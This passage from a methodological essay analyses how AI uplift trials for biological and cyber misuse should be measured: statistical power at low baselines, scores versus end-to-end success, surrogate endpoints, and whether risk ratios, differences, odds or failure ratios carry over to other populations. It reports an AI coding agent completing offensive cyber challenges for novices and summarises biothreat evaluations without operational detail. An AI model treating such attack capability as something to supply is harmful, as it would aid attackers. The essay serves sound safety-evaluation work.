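| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | about 1,050 | 1, 11 |

Detecting a doubling takes roughly 20 successes in the control arm and 40 in the AI arm, whatever the baseline, but a lower baseline means more people must take part to produce them. Detecting a tenfold increase from 0.1% takes far fewer successes than detecting a doubling, but still five times as many participants as detecting a doubling from 10%.

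Normal approximations can be poor when a trial expects only one success in an arm. In this case the error is small, and Fisher's test with 1,050 people per arm has about 78% power. But a trial with enough power to detect an effect may still measure it imprecisely. At a baseline of 0.1%, there is a 35% chance that no one in the control arm succeeds, which leaves the ratio undefined. If one person succeeds in the control arm and ten succeed with AI, the estimated ratio is 10, with an approximate confidence interval from 1.3 to 78.

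The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Most of the cost was fixed, so a larger trial wouldn't cost proportionally more, but a trial with 2,100 participants would mean recruiting nearly 14 times as many people and supervising them for eight weeks. That added work is a large part of the reason to measure partial progress as well as final success.

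Whether repeating the trial at its original size would be worthwhile depends on how much newer models help. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the baseline stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 62,000 people per arm to distinguish it from 7%, and about 650 per arm to distinguish it from 11%. But if AI added 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger effect, about 80 people per arm would be enough.

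## Using scores and partial progress in place of rare success

A research team that can't recruit thousands of people can measure something more common than complete success. It can count the steps each participant finishes, mark written work against a rubric (a list of what earns points), or ask questions and report the share answered correctly. These measures give information about people who never complete the whole task, so even a small trial can detect an effect.

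Suppose a task has five steps, and participants pass each one 30% of the time without AI and 45% of the time with it. With the same power and significance level as before, a trial needs about 160 people per arm to detect the improvement on one step. If the steps are independent, it needs about 630 per arm to detect the resulting improvement in end-to-end success. If every participant attempts all five steps, 32 people per arm provide 160 attempts, but the trial would need more than 32 because one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

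Converting a score into a probability of success requires assumptions, and errors in those assumptions distort the ratio and the difference in different ways.

### Where the rubric puts zero

Suppose the average score is 10 out of 100 without AI and 20 with it, so the ratio is 2. If the examiner adds a section worth 10 points that everyone gets right, the averages become 20 and 30, and the ratio falls to 1.5, though nobody's ability has changed. If instead everyone had earned 9 of their original points for trivial work, removing those points would lower the averages to 1 and 11 and raise the ratio to 11.

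Scores with an arbitrary zero can't be meaningfully compared as ratios, and the same is true of Celsius temperatures. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only a convention. Ratios of success probabilities do have a fixed meaning, because a probability of zero means that nobody succeeds.

Test scores often include points earned by guessing. On a test with four options per question, random guessing earns 25% on average. If AI raises the average score from 35% to 60%, the ratio of the scores is 1.7, but the margin above chance grows from 10 to 35 percentage points, a ratio of 3.5.

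Adding points that everyone earns does not change the difference between two average scores. The difference is still an imperfect measure because it depends on how many points each step earns, and a point for an easy step counts as much as a point for the step that stops most people.

### OpenAI's ten-point scale

An early example is the trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Half of the 100 participants were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10.

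Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the experts had a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show that expertise makes AI more useful.

Reporting differences made sense, since everyone gets at least 1 point on this scale and that would distort a ratio. But a gain of 0.88 points could mean that almost every expert improved by about a point without any of them reaching 10, the only score that represents successful completion. It could also mean that one expert in ten went from 1 to 10 while the others stayed where they were. The average gain is about the same in both cases, but only the second raises the success rate, by about ten percentage points.

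OpenAI also counted the participants who scored at least 8. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it reached that level, but the differences were again not statistically significant. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except the first, so the researchers learned little from analyzing those levels. Moving the cutoff closer to real success brought back the problem of rare successes, which scores were supposed to solve.

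To tie scores more closely to success, the rubric gave participants who missed a basic step no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, because in practice the mistake would have ended the attempt. A rubric that only adds up correct statements would give points to a plan that fails at the start.

### A fourfold gain in accuracy

The 4.16-fold improvement that Zhang and colleagues reported is also a gain in scores. Their study, led by the AI data company Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered short questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.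 Participants with AI could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

The raw average scores include these:

| Benchmark | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
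| ABC-Bench (one coding task) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.92 |

AI helped most on the Virology Capabilities Test when measured by the ratio, but most on the coding task when measured by the difference, which was almost three times as large there. Both arms scored zero on another of the three ABC-Bench coding tasks, so the ratio can be undefined even on a benchmark.

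Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight on which the AI arm didn't outscore the control arm. Everyone who attempted it received the key scientific paper, and the researchers suspect that this removed much of the work AI would have helped with. The control arm's high score is consistent with that.

The headline figure of 4.16 combines all the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a gain in accuracy, but they label its confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. They also give adjusted accuracies of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. A rise from 5% to 17.5% is an odds ratio of 4.0 and a risk ratio of 3.5, while a 4.16-fold rise in accuracy from 5% would reach 21%. The headline figure is therefore almost certainly an odds ratio. For other yes-or-no outcomes in the study, the researchers used logistic mixed models, which allow for differences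 between participants and between questions, and the headline figure probably comes from a similar model. Accuracy with AI was about three and a half times accuracy without it, a gain of 12 to 13 percentage points.

That is a large effect, and the interval is far from 1. But the short-question results come from only ten people, who answered 206 questions in total, and the researchers alternated the conditions in a fixed order instead of randomizing them.

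A bigger difficulty is that the AI can answer the questions itself. About 80% of participants with AI asked a model for a direct answer at least once, and on most benchmarks the best model working alone scored higher than novices using AI. The score with AI therefore partly measures the model's knowledge, which a novice can copy without understanding it. Nobody can copy a laboratory technique this way. In the Active Site trial, which used models from the same period, the pooled estimate for a typical task was only 1.42. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the participants and tasks were different, but one would expect a gap in this direction.

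### Five steps in a row

When success requires passing every step, small improvements at each step multiply. In the five-step task above, AI raises the chance of passing each step from 30% to 45%. If the steps are independent, end-to-end success rises from 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, to 0.45⁵, or 1.85%. The ratio of success with AI to success without it is 1.5 for each step and 1.5⁵, or 7.6, for the whole task.

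| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing one step | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 15 points |
| Average steps passed before the first failure | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 0.38 steps |
| Passing all five steps | 0.24% | 1.85% | 7.6 | 1.6 points |
| Passing all five, plus a sixth that AI doesn't help | 0.024% | 0.185% | 7.6 | 0.16 points |

A researcher who scored participants by the share of steps passed would report an uplift of 1.5×, or 15 percentage points. That ratio is one-fifth of the ratio for end-to-end success, while the difference is more than nine times as large. Scores can therefore make AI look less dangerous when uplift is reported as a ratio and more dangerous when it is reported as a difference.

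The sixth step in the last row has a 10% success rate in both arms. It multiplies both arms' overall success probabilities by 0.1, which leaves their ratio unchanged but cuts their difference to a tenth. If such a step remains between a trial's final task and a real attack, the trial's ratio still applies to the full undertaking, but its difference is too large. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Their ratio would carry over unchanged only if AI made no difference to those steps and the steps were equally hard for the people who succeeded in each arm.

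Independence is a strong assumption, because the same person attempts every step. At the opposite extreme, 30% of people can do all five steps without AI, everyone else can do none, and AI raises the capable share to 45%. The success rates are then 30% and 45% both for each step and for the whole task. The end-to-end ratio is 1.5 instead of 7.6, and the difference is 15 percentage points instead of 1.6. Readers can't distinguish these cases using step-by-step success rates unless the researchers also report how often the same people passed several steps.

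The Active Site trial falls in between. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If those two had been independent, about 2.2% of the control arm and 2.8% of the AI arm would have completed both. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Nine successes are only rough evidence, but they suggest that the same capable people tended to succeed at both steps. If so, improvements on single steps would compound less than the calculation assuming independence implies.

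### Description or estimation

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each stage of a three-day procedure. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

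On the first attempt, four of the five control participants passed day one, one of those four passed day two, and that person also passed day three. With AI, all five participants passed day one, three passed day two, and all three passed day three. Dividing the AI pass rate by the control pass rate for each day gives ratios of 1.25, 2.4 and 1, which multiply to the end-to-end ratio of 3. Most of the apparent benefit came on day two.

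The result depends heavily on which outcome is counted. After a second attempt, successes totaled four with AI and three without, a ratio of 1.33. The researchers checked the samples for the protein and confirmed it for three people with AI and two without, a ratio of 1.5. Staff had also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both arms.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They also want tasks that few or no control participants can complete, because an easy task leaves AI little room to help. That pushes the baseline toward zero, where small trials can't estimate a ratio. To get around this, they suggest dividing the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing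 an earlier one, and recording mistakes as well as whether people pass.

This kind of observation can reveal things that a success rate can't. While preparing the study, the researchers found that an earlier AI system kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. This shows how AI can slow a novice down. It also suggests that having models refuse to give instructions for operating laboratory equipment could be a safeguard.

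Although part of their case is that nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a single go/no-go decision, companies do use them to decide on safeguards, as Anthropic did with its in-house trials. OpenAI designed its trial as a possible "tripwire" for further testing. Whoever makes these decisions has to judge how much more likely success has become. If the researchers don't estimate this, the decision-maker will, probably with less evidence.

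A study can also report estimates without significance tests. For the first attempt at Los Alamos, the difference is 40 percentage points, with an interval from about −16 to 73 by Newcombe's method. The interval shows that ten people are too few to determine the size of the effect, but researchers can still describe what happened on day two.

OpenAI was also dissatisfied with significance tests, but for a different reason. The usual tests are designed to limit false alarms, but in this field missing a real danger may do much more harm. That is a reason to use different error rates, and it makes careful estimation more important.

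### Help with the first steps

If AI helps with some steps much more than others, an average score can hide which steps improved. In the five-step task, suppose AI raises the first step from 30% to 90% and does nothing for the rest. The average share of steps passed rises from 30% to 42%, and end-to-end success reaches 0.73%. If AI had instead raised every step to 42%, the average score would be the same, but end-to-end success would be 1.3%.

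In the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each simulated attack. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them better at every later stage. A score that weighted each question equally would have counted this early progress in full, even though hardly anyone finished the harder attacks.

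The trial's completion gains on the easiest attack (18 points for novices, 5 for technical participants) are absolute, while its speed results are relative. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The speed results were not statistically significant either, and comparing only people who finished undoes the randomization. If AI helped weaker novices finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, they would lower the AI arm's average speed, and the ratio would understate the benefit.

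Both outcomes suggest a larger benefit for novices, but being twice as fast isn't the same as being twice as likely to succeed. Working faster raises the success rate mainly when people would otherwise run out of time, and it doesn't help someone who is stuck.

Months later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs itself. Using newer models, available in April 2026, it solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a process stalled. They tested agents rather than running a new two-arm trial, and the targets had no active defenders. But the result means that a person who can install the software can now complete attacks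 that almost nobody in the 2025 trial could, with or without AI.

The arithmetic of chained steps helps explain how such a jump can happen. If a task has five independent steps, a 45% success rate on each gives end-to-end success of 1.85%, a 90% rate gives 59%, and a 99% rate gives 95%. Doubling the rate for each step from 45% to 90% multiplies end-to-end success by 32. The completion rate can therefore stay close to zero while AI improves considerably at every step, and then rise very quickly. While the completion rate is still close to zero, partial progress is the more useful warning.

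### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long used substitutes, called surrogates, for rare outcomes. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes them as events in the course of a disease that researchers believe are precursors of the outcome they care about. High blood pressure is the standard example. Lowering it doesn't immediately benefit a patient, but trials have shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a trial of a new blood-pressure drug doesn't have to wait for those. Like partial scores, surrogates are useful because they occur more often than the final outcome, which allows trials to be smaller and shorter.

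Surrogate outcomes can also be badly wrong. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from arrhythmia. In another trial, a drug for severe sepsis helped patients recover from shock within 72 hours but raised mortality.

Medical guidance therefore asks for two kinds of evidence, described in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. Across individuals, the surrogate must be strongly associated with the final outcome. Across trials, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate must also have a larger effect on the final outcome, which was not true of the heart drugs.

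For uplift, the individual-level link is easy to establish when a score counts required steps, since nobody can finish without passing them. The trial-level link is much harder to establish. Researchers would need several trials that measured both scores and end-to-end success, with enough successes to compare, but they use scores because success is rare. The Active Site trial measured both, and the AI arm led on nearly every step but did not complete the task more often. The numbers are too small to tell whether the steps were a poor surrogate or the lack of improvement in completion was due to chance.

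Partial progress is most likely to predict final success when it covers every required step, including the hardest, and when participants have to do each step themselves. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a modest improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. A bottleneck also limits absolute uplift. End-to-end success can't be more common than success at any required step, so if only 2% of people with AI can pass one of the steps, AI can't add more than two percentage points to end-to-end success, though this doesn't limit the ratio of success rates with and without AI.

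A score can also improve for reasons mostly unrelated to ability. OpenAI noted that answers written with GPT-4 may have scored higher for completeness because language models write at length, while people searching the internet don't record every detail they find. In the Active Site trial, participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control arm, but Hong and colleagues found that the two groups were about equally likely to request the right ones. Measuring progress by the speed of the first request would therefore have overstated the uplift.

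SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune measurements used to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Researchers would identify where participants in a laboratory trial failed or succeeded with AI, then find or write benchmark questions that test models on the same problems. If a new model did better on those questions, they could estimate its effect on people without repeating the whole trial. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again, compared with millions for a large trial. But SecureBio acknowledges that the connection between benchmark scores and potential harm is still poorly understood, and that real-world effects may jump when a model crosses a threshold nobody can identify in advance. Researchers would therefore need to check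 a correlate based on one generation of models against new trials as models improve.

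## Applying a trial result to people with a different baseline

Suppose a trial finds that 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 40% succeed with it. The evaluator is worried about a different group whose baseline is only 0.1%, perhaps because its members have less skill or worse equipment, or face a harder version of the task. To predict how many of them would succeed with AI, the evaluator has to assume that some feature of the trial result is the same for this group, and the prediction depends on which feature they choose.

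| Measure held constant | Value in the trial | Predicted success with AI at a baseline of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 0.2% |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 0.27% |
| Risk difference | 20 points | 20.1% |
| Failure ratio | 0.75 | 25.1% |

All four rows describe the trial correctly, but the highest prediction is 125 times the lowest. To choose between them, the evaluator needs to know which measure, if any, is portable here, meaning that it keeps its value when applied to people with a different baseline.

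Doctors face the same problem when a patient's risk differs from that of the people in a study, and they usually hold the ratio constant. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, advise reviewers to calculate a separate risk difference for each group by applying the relative effect to the group's baseline risk. They recommend this because relative effects have on average been more consistent between studies. Colnet and colleagues give an example in which the relative effect was the same at two baselines. Drugs for high blood pressure cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% both in patients with a baseline risk of 20% and in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5%. The risk difference was eight percentage points in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

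An evaluator who followed this practice would predict 0.2%. But Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) point out in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* that the assumptions of a constant risk ratio and a constant odds ratio both come from experience, not theory. Experience with blood pressure drugs may be a poor guide to AI, so it is worth working out how each measure should behave given how AI helps.

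### When AI improves one necessary step

Suppose success requires one step that AI makes easier and several others that it doesn't affect. Let *a* be the chance of passing the first step without AI, *a′* the chance with AI, and *r* the chance of passing all the others. If the steps are independent,

p0 = a × r and p1 = a′ × r

so

p1/p0 = a′/a

p1 − p0 = (a′ − a) × r

The chance of passing the other steps, *r*, cancels out of the ratio but not the difference. In the trial, *a* might be 40%, *a′* 80% and *r* 50%, which gives the observed success rates of 20% without AI and 40% with it. Outside the trial, the other steps might be hard enough to lower *r* to 0.25%. The baseline is then 0.1%, and AI raises it to 0.2%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 0.1.

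This result depends on why the baseline is lower. Suppose instead that *r* is still 50% but, without AI, only 0.2% of the people outside the trial can pass the step it helps with. Their baseline is again 0.1%. If AI gives everyone the same usable answer, *a′* may still be 80%, and 40% of them would then succeed, as in the trial. The ratio is now 400, and none of the four measures has stayed constant. Before using the ratio, an evaluator therefore has to find out which steps stop the people of interest and whether AI helps with those.

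Success at one step may also not be independent of success at the others. People who pass a step only because AI helped them may be worse than average at the steps that follow. If that gap widens as the other steps get harder, the ratio outside the trial will be smaller than the ratio inside it.

### When AI opens a second route

AI may also offer a separate way to succeed, for example by doing the whole task itself. Let *q* be the chance that this new route works, and assume it works equally often for people who would have succeeded unaided and people who wouldn't. A person with AI fails only if both routes fail, so

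1 − p1 = (1 − p0)(1 − q)

p1 = 1 − (1 − p0)(1 − q)

The failure ratio is 1 − q at every baseline. The risk difference is q(1 − p0), which is close to q when the baseline is low. The risk ratio is 1 − q + q/p0, which grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero.

A second route that works 25% of the time would also produce the trial's result, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.4. The two explanations agree at the trial's baseline and diverge below it:

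| Baseline | With AI, if it doubles the chance of passing a necessary step | With AI, if it adds a route that works 25% of the time | Risk ratio for the added route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 2 |
| 5% | 10% | 28.8% | 5.8 |
| 1% | 2% | 25.8% | 25.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 25.1% | 251 |

Colnet and colleagues illustrate the second route with Huitfeldt's example of Russian roulette. A hypothetical trial forces some people to play once and counts deaths over the next 28 days. The gun kills one player in six, but it changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise have survived the month. For healthy people, playing multiplies the risk of death many times. For people already close to death, it raises the risk very little, whether measured as a ratio or a difference. The failure ratio, which here is the survival rate with the game divided by the rate without it, is five-sixths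 for everyone.

The cyber agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested look like a second route. They solved every challenge without real expertise from the user, so *q* was close to 1 on those tasks. In the Active Site laboratory trial, AI could only advise, and participants had to do each step by hand.

Many systems will do some of both. If AI multiplies a person's chance on the old route by *k* and also adds a new route, then

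p1 = 1 − (1 − k × p0)(1 − q)

Many combinations of *k* and *q* fit a rise from 20% to 40%:

| Multiplier on the old route (*k*) | Chance that the new route works (*q*) | Predicted success with AI at a baseline of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 1.97 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 25.1% |

In the second row, the new route accounts for only 0.6 of the 20 percentage points that AI adds in the trial, which is too little for a trial of ordinary size to detect. But at a baseline of 0.1%, it makes success with AI six times as common as the constant ratio predicts. Relying on the ratio for reassurance is therefore risky even when AI mostly helps with a necessary step, because a small second route matters most for people with the lowest baseline.

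### Telling the two apart with trial data

A single pair of success rates can't distinguish these explanations, but a trial that includes people with different baselines can. If AI improves a necessary step, a graph of p1 against p0 is a straight line through the origin. If AI adds a second route, the line starts at *q*, because even people with almost no chance of succeeding without AI succeed about *q* of the time with it.

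In the example, people with a 5% baseline would succeed 10% of the time with AI under the first explanation and 29% under the second. Testing about 30 such people with AI would give roughly 80% power to distinguish these rates if the predictions from the rest of the trial were precise. In practice, more people would be needed, because the predictions are themselves estimates from the trial.

Researchers can also test people who have the very low baseline. Such a group can't provide a useful estimate of the ratio, but even a small one can rule out a strong second route. If none of 30 people succeed with AI, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on their success rate, which excludes the predictions of 20.1% and 25.1%. Excluding the 1.2% prediction would take about 250 people with no successes.

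Researchers can also change the difficulty of a step that AI doesn't help with. If that step is necessary, halving the chance of completing it should halve success in both arms. If AI lets people avoid it, success should fall much more in the control arm. Transcripts and notebooks, like those that Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed, can show whether people who succeeded with AI completed the usual steps or avoided them.

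The published laboratory results allow a crude check. In the Active Site trial, cell culture succeeded for 55% of people without AI and 69% with it. If AI produced this gain by giving people a second route to success, that route would have to work 31% of the time. The same route would have raised success at RNA quantification from the 7% baseline to about 36%, but only 10% of people with AI succeeded. Applying the cell culture ratio of 1.25 to that baseline predicts between 8% and 9%, which is much closer. This evidence is weak because the gain in cell culture could be due to chance and AI might help differently with different tasks, but it fits the idea that these models gave advice on steps that people still had to carry out themselves.

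All of these tests require a trial that varies whatever makes the real baseline low. Comparing students with professionals shows how uplift changes with skill, but not what happens when the obstacle is money, equipment or the need to avoid detection.

### Huitfeldt's case for the failure ratio

Sheps advised using the failure ratio for harmful exposures, and Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) give a causal argument for doing so in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* They imagine hidden characteristics as switches that determine whether a treatment affects a person.

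Their example is penicillin, which causes anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, in some patients. Suppose penicillin triggers the reaction in people with a certain gene and never prevents it in anyone. If the gene is equally common in two groups of patients and unrelated to their other risks of anaphylaxis, the failure ratio will be the same in both groups, whatever their baselines. This is the second route again, where *q* is the share of people who have the gene.

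The risk ratio would stay constant only if a different kind of gene protected people from anaphylaxis of every cause as long as they avoided penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this unrealistic and suggest an evolutionary reason for the asymmetry. Virtually none of our ancestors took penicillin, so natural selection didn't remove genes that cause a reaction to it, but a gene that prevented all allergies in people who never took the drug would have spread to everyone. They conclude that the failure ratio is usually the better choice when a treatment raises the risk of an outcome, and the risk ratio when it lowers the risk.

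The choice of ratio can change a medical decision. An Israeli study found that Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with a baseline risk of 1% would predict a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, but would predict about 1.0027% using the failure ratio from the same study.

Here the ratio gives the alarming prediction because the patient's baseline is much higher than the study's, but it gives the reassuring one in the 20%-to-40% example because the baseline outside the trial is lower. An evaluator therefore can't be cautious just by always choosing the same measure.

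Huitfeldt notes that researchers have arrived at Sheps's idea independently in fields including entomology, toxicology, psychology and philosophy. This suggests that second routes are common. But the argument for preferring the failure ratio depends on the kinds of causes found in medicine, and the causes of success at a difficult task are often different. Any one of many causes is enough to produce anaphylaxis, whereas an attacker must meet every requirement of a complicated attack. Tasks therefore commonly involve a kind of switch that would be unrealistic for an allergy. A person who can't do a required step will fail without AI, however good they are at everything else, and AI may remove that obstacle.

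So Sheps's rule isn't enough to choose a ratio for uplift trials, even though AI raises the probability of the outcome. The failure ratio suits systems that can do most of the task themselves, while the risk ratio suits systems that help with one requirement among many.

Huitfeldt and colleagues state two further conditions that also apply to AI. The first is that the intervention must not help some people and harm others, or at least that one effect must be much more common than the other. AI can violate this condition, since bad advice may cause someone to fail who would have succeeded alone. The second is that the hidden switches must be unrelated to the baseline. If more capable people are also better at getting useful answers from AI, *q* will be lower in the group with the 0.1% baseline. If *q* is 5% in that group instead of 25%, about 5.1% of them will succeed. Huitfeldt and colleagues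 acknowledge that their case is purely theoretical, and say that testing whether the failure ratio is stable for interventions that raise risk should be a priority.

### Are ratios more stable across studies?

Epidemiologists have tried to find the most portable measure by comparing trials of the same treatment on people with different baselines. That measure should vary least between the trials. Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*, compared the odds ratio, the risk difference and two versions of the risk ratio to find which was most likely to be consistent when control-group event rates vary. His paper became a standard reference for the view that ratios are more stable than differences.

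Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, question whether the risk difference varies more between studies than the odds ratio does. Much of the evidence that it does came from tests of homogeneity, which check whether an effect varies between studies by more than chance would produce. These tests rejected homogeneity in 47% of cases for the risk difference and 35% for the odds ratio. Shrier and colleagues show that the gap could come from differences in the tests' statistical power.

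They simulated two populations with 75 people in each treatment group. In one population, 20.6% recovered with or without treatment. In the other, treatment raised recovery from 27% to 46%. Since treatment had no effect in the first population and some effect in the second, its effect differed on every scale. But the test detected this variation 47% of the time with the risk difference and 35% of the time with the odds ratio, the same figures as in the surveys. Other examples show the opposite pattern. They therefore call claims that the risk difference varies more "at best, tentative".

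In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) estimated the size of the variation instead of relying on the test alone. They reanalyzed 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews using I², which estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. I² was zero for 48% of the risk differences and about 56% of the ratios. It was higher for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and lower in 10% to 15%. Results were similar with a second statistic and when the analysis was limited to one meta-analysis per review.

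Zhao and colleagues present this result as supporting evidence rather than proof, because I² can be unreliable when there are few studies or few events. Still, the pattern holds across a very large number of meta-analyses, which justifies some confidence that ratios are more stable in medicine.

That confidence only partly applies to uplift. Many medical treatments prevent bad outcomes, and a treatment can't prevent more strokes than would have happened without it. A drug that lowers the risk of stroke from 20% to 12% can't lower a risk of 1.5% by the same eight points. The difference has to shrink as the baseline falls, so it will look unstable across trials with different baselines. AI that raises the probability of success doesn't face this limit, because success can rise from 0.1% to 20.1%. Huitfeldt and colleagues likewise describe Deeks's evidence as convincing for treatments that reduce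 risk, but don't extend that conclusion to treatments that increase risk. A similar body of evidence is missing for interventions that make a rare success more common.

### The odds ratio and collapsibility

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argued that medicine should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio, which they regarded as independent of the baseline. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, called this reasoning circular because it assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant. They also examined how both ratios correlated with baseline risk in 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses and rejected the claim that odds ratios are portable.

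Some also argue on theoretical grounds that the odds ratio should vary less. Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) agreed with Shrier and colleagues about power but were surprised that the latter had left out this argument. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, answers that such arguments establish a different property, called variation independence. For example, an odds ratio of 9 is possible at any baseline, while a risk ratio of 9 is impossible once the baseline exceeds 11%. This property makes the odds ratio convenient in a statistical model, but it doesn't show that the odds ratio stays constant when the baseline changes.

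This dispute is intense, but it matters less when success is rare. In the opening example, the odds ratio predicts 0.27% and the risk ratio predicts 0.2%. That difference of about a third is small compared with the hundredfold gap between those predictions and the other two.

The odds ratio does have a more serious problem for trials that mix different kinds of people. Take a trial in which half the participants are novices and half are experts:

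| | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 1% | 8.3% | 7.3 points | 8.3 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Experts | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 | 0.20 | 9 |
| Everyone | 25.5% | 49.2% | 23.7 points | 1.9 | 0.68 | 2.8 |

The odds ratio is 9 for both novices and experts but 2.8 for everyone together, even though randomization balanced the arms perfectly. The combined odds ratio isn't an average of the two groups' odds ratios, because the odds of an average probability differ from the average of the odds.

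A measure is collapsible if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the groups, with positive weights that depend only on the groups' sizes and baselines. The risk difference, risk ratio and failure ratio are collapsible, but the odds ratio isn't. Colnet and colleagues give an example in which a drug's odds ratio is 0.17 both for women and for everyone else, but 0.26 overall. The number needed to treat isn't collapsible either, although its overall value always falls between the groups' values.

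Huitfeldt and colleagues show that if two populations contain the same mix of people who do and don't respond to an intervention, that alone can make the risk ratio or the failure ratio constant between them, depending on the mechanism. It makes the odds ratio constant only if every other measure is constant too, or if the intervention has no effect. A researcher therefore can't justify assuming a constant odds ratio by reasoning about who responds to AI.

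Collapsible measures can also mislead readers who ignore the weights. The overall risk difference weights each group by its number of people, so 23.7 is the simple average of 7.3 and 40. The overall risk ratio weights each group by its share of the control arm's successes. Experts supply 50 of every 51 such successes in the example, so the overall ratio of 1.9 almost entirely reflects their results. It reflects very little of the effect on novices, for whom AI multiplied success by 8.3. When a trial recruits people of mixed ability, a single overall ratio mostly measures uplift for those most likely to succeed without AI.

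### Reweighting the groups

Collapsibility gives researchers a way to apply a result to a population with a different mix of people. Suppose that novices make up 95% of the population of interest and experts 5%. If each group's risk difference is the same as in the trial, the overall difference is

0.95 × 7.3 + 0.05 × 40 ≈ 9.0 points

This calculation uses only the share of people in each group. To reweight the risk ratio, the evaluator also needs each group's baseline in the new population, because the weights depend on those baselines. If the baselines match those in the trial, the new risk ratio is 3.6. The evaluator can't reweight the odds ratio, and would have to predict p0 and p1 separately and calculate a new odds ratio from them.

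Colnet and colleagues build on this to argue that the risk difference is easier to generalize. They distinguish characteristics that affect only the baseline from those that change the size of the effect. To carry over a risk difference, researchers need to measure only the characteristics that change the effect and differ between the two populations, while for the other measures they generally need to measure every differing characteristic that affects the outcome.

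In one simulation, six characteristics influenced a continuous outcome. Three of them changed the treatment's effect, four were distributed differently in the new population, and only two met both conditions. Adjusting for those two was enough to recover the correct difference, while the other measures required adjusting for all four that were distributed differently. Needing fewer characteristics could be an advantage in a misuse trial, since evaluators know so little about the people they are worried about.

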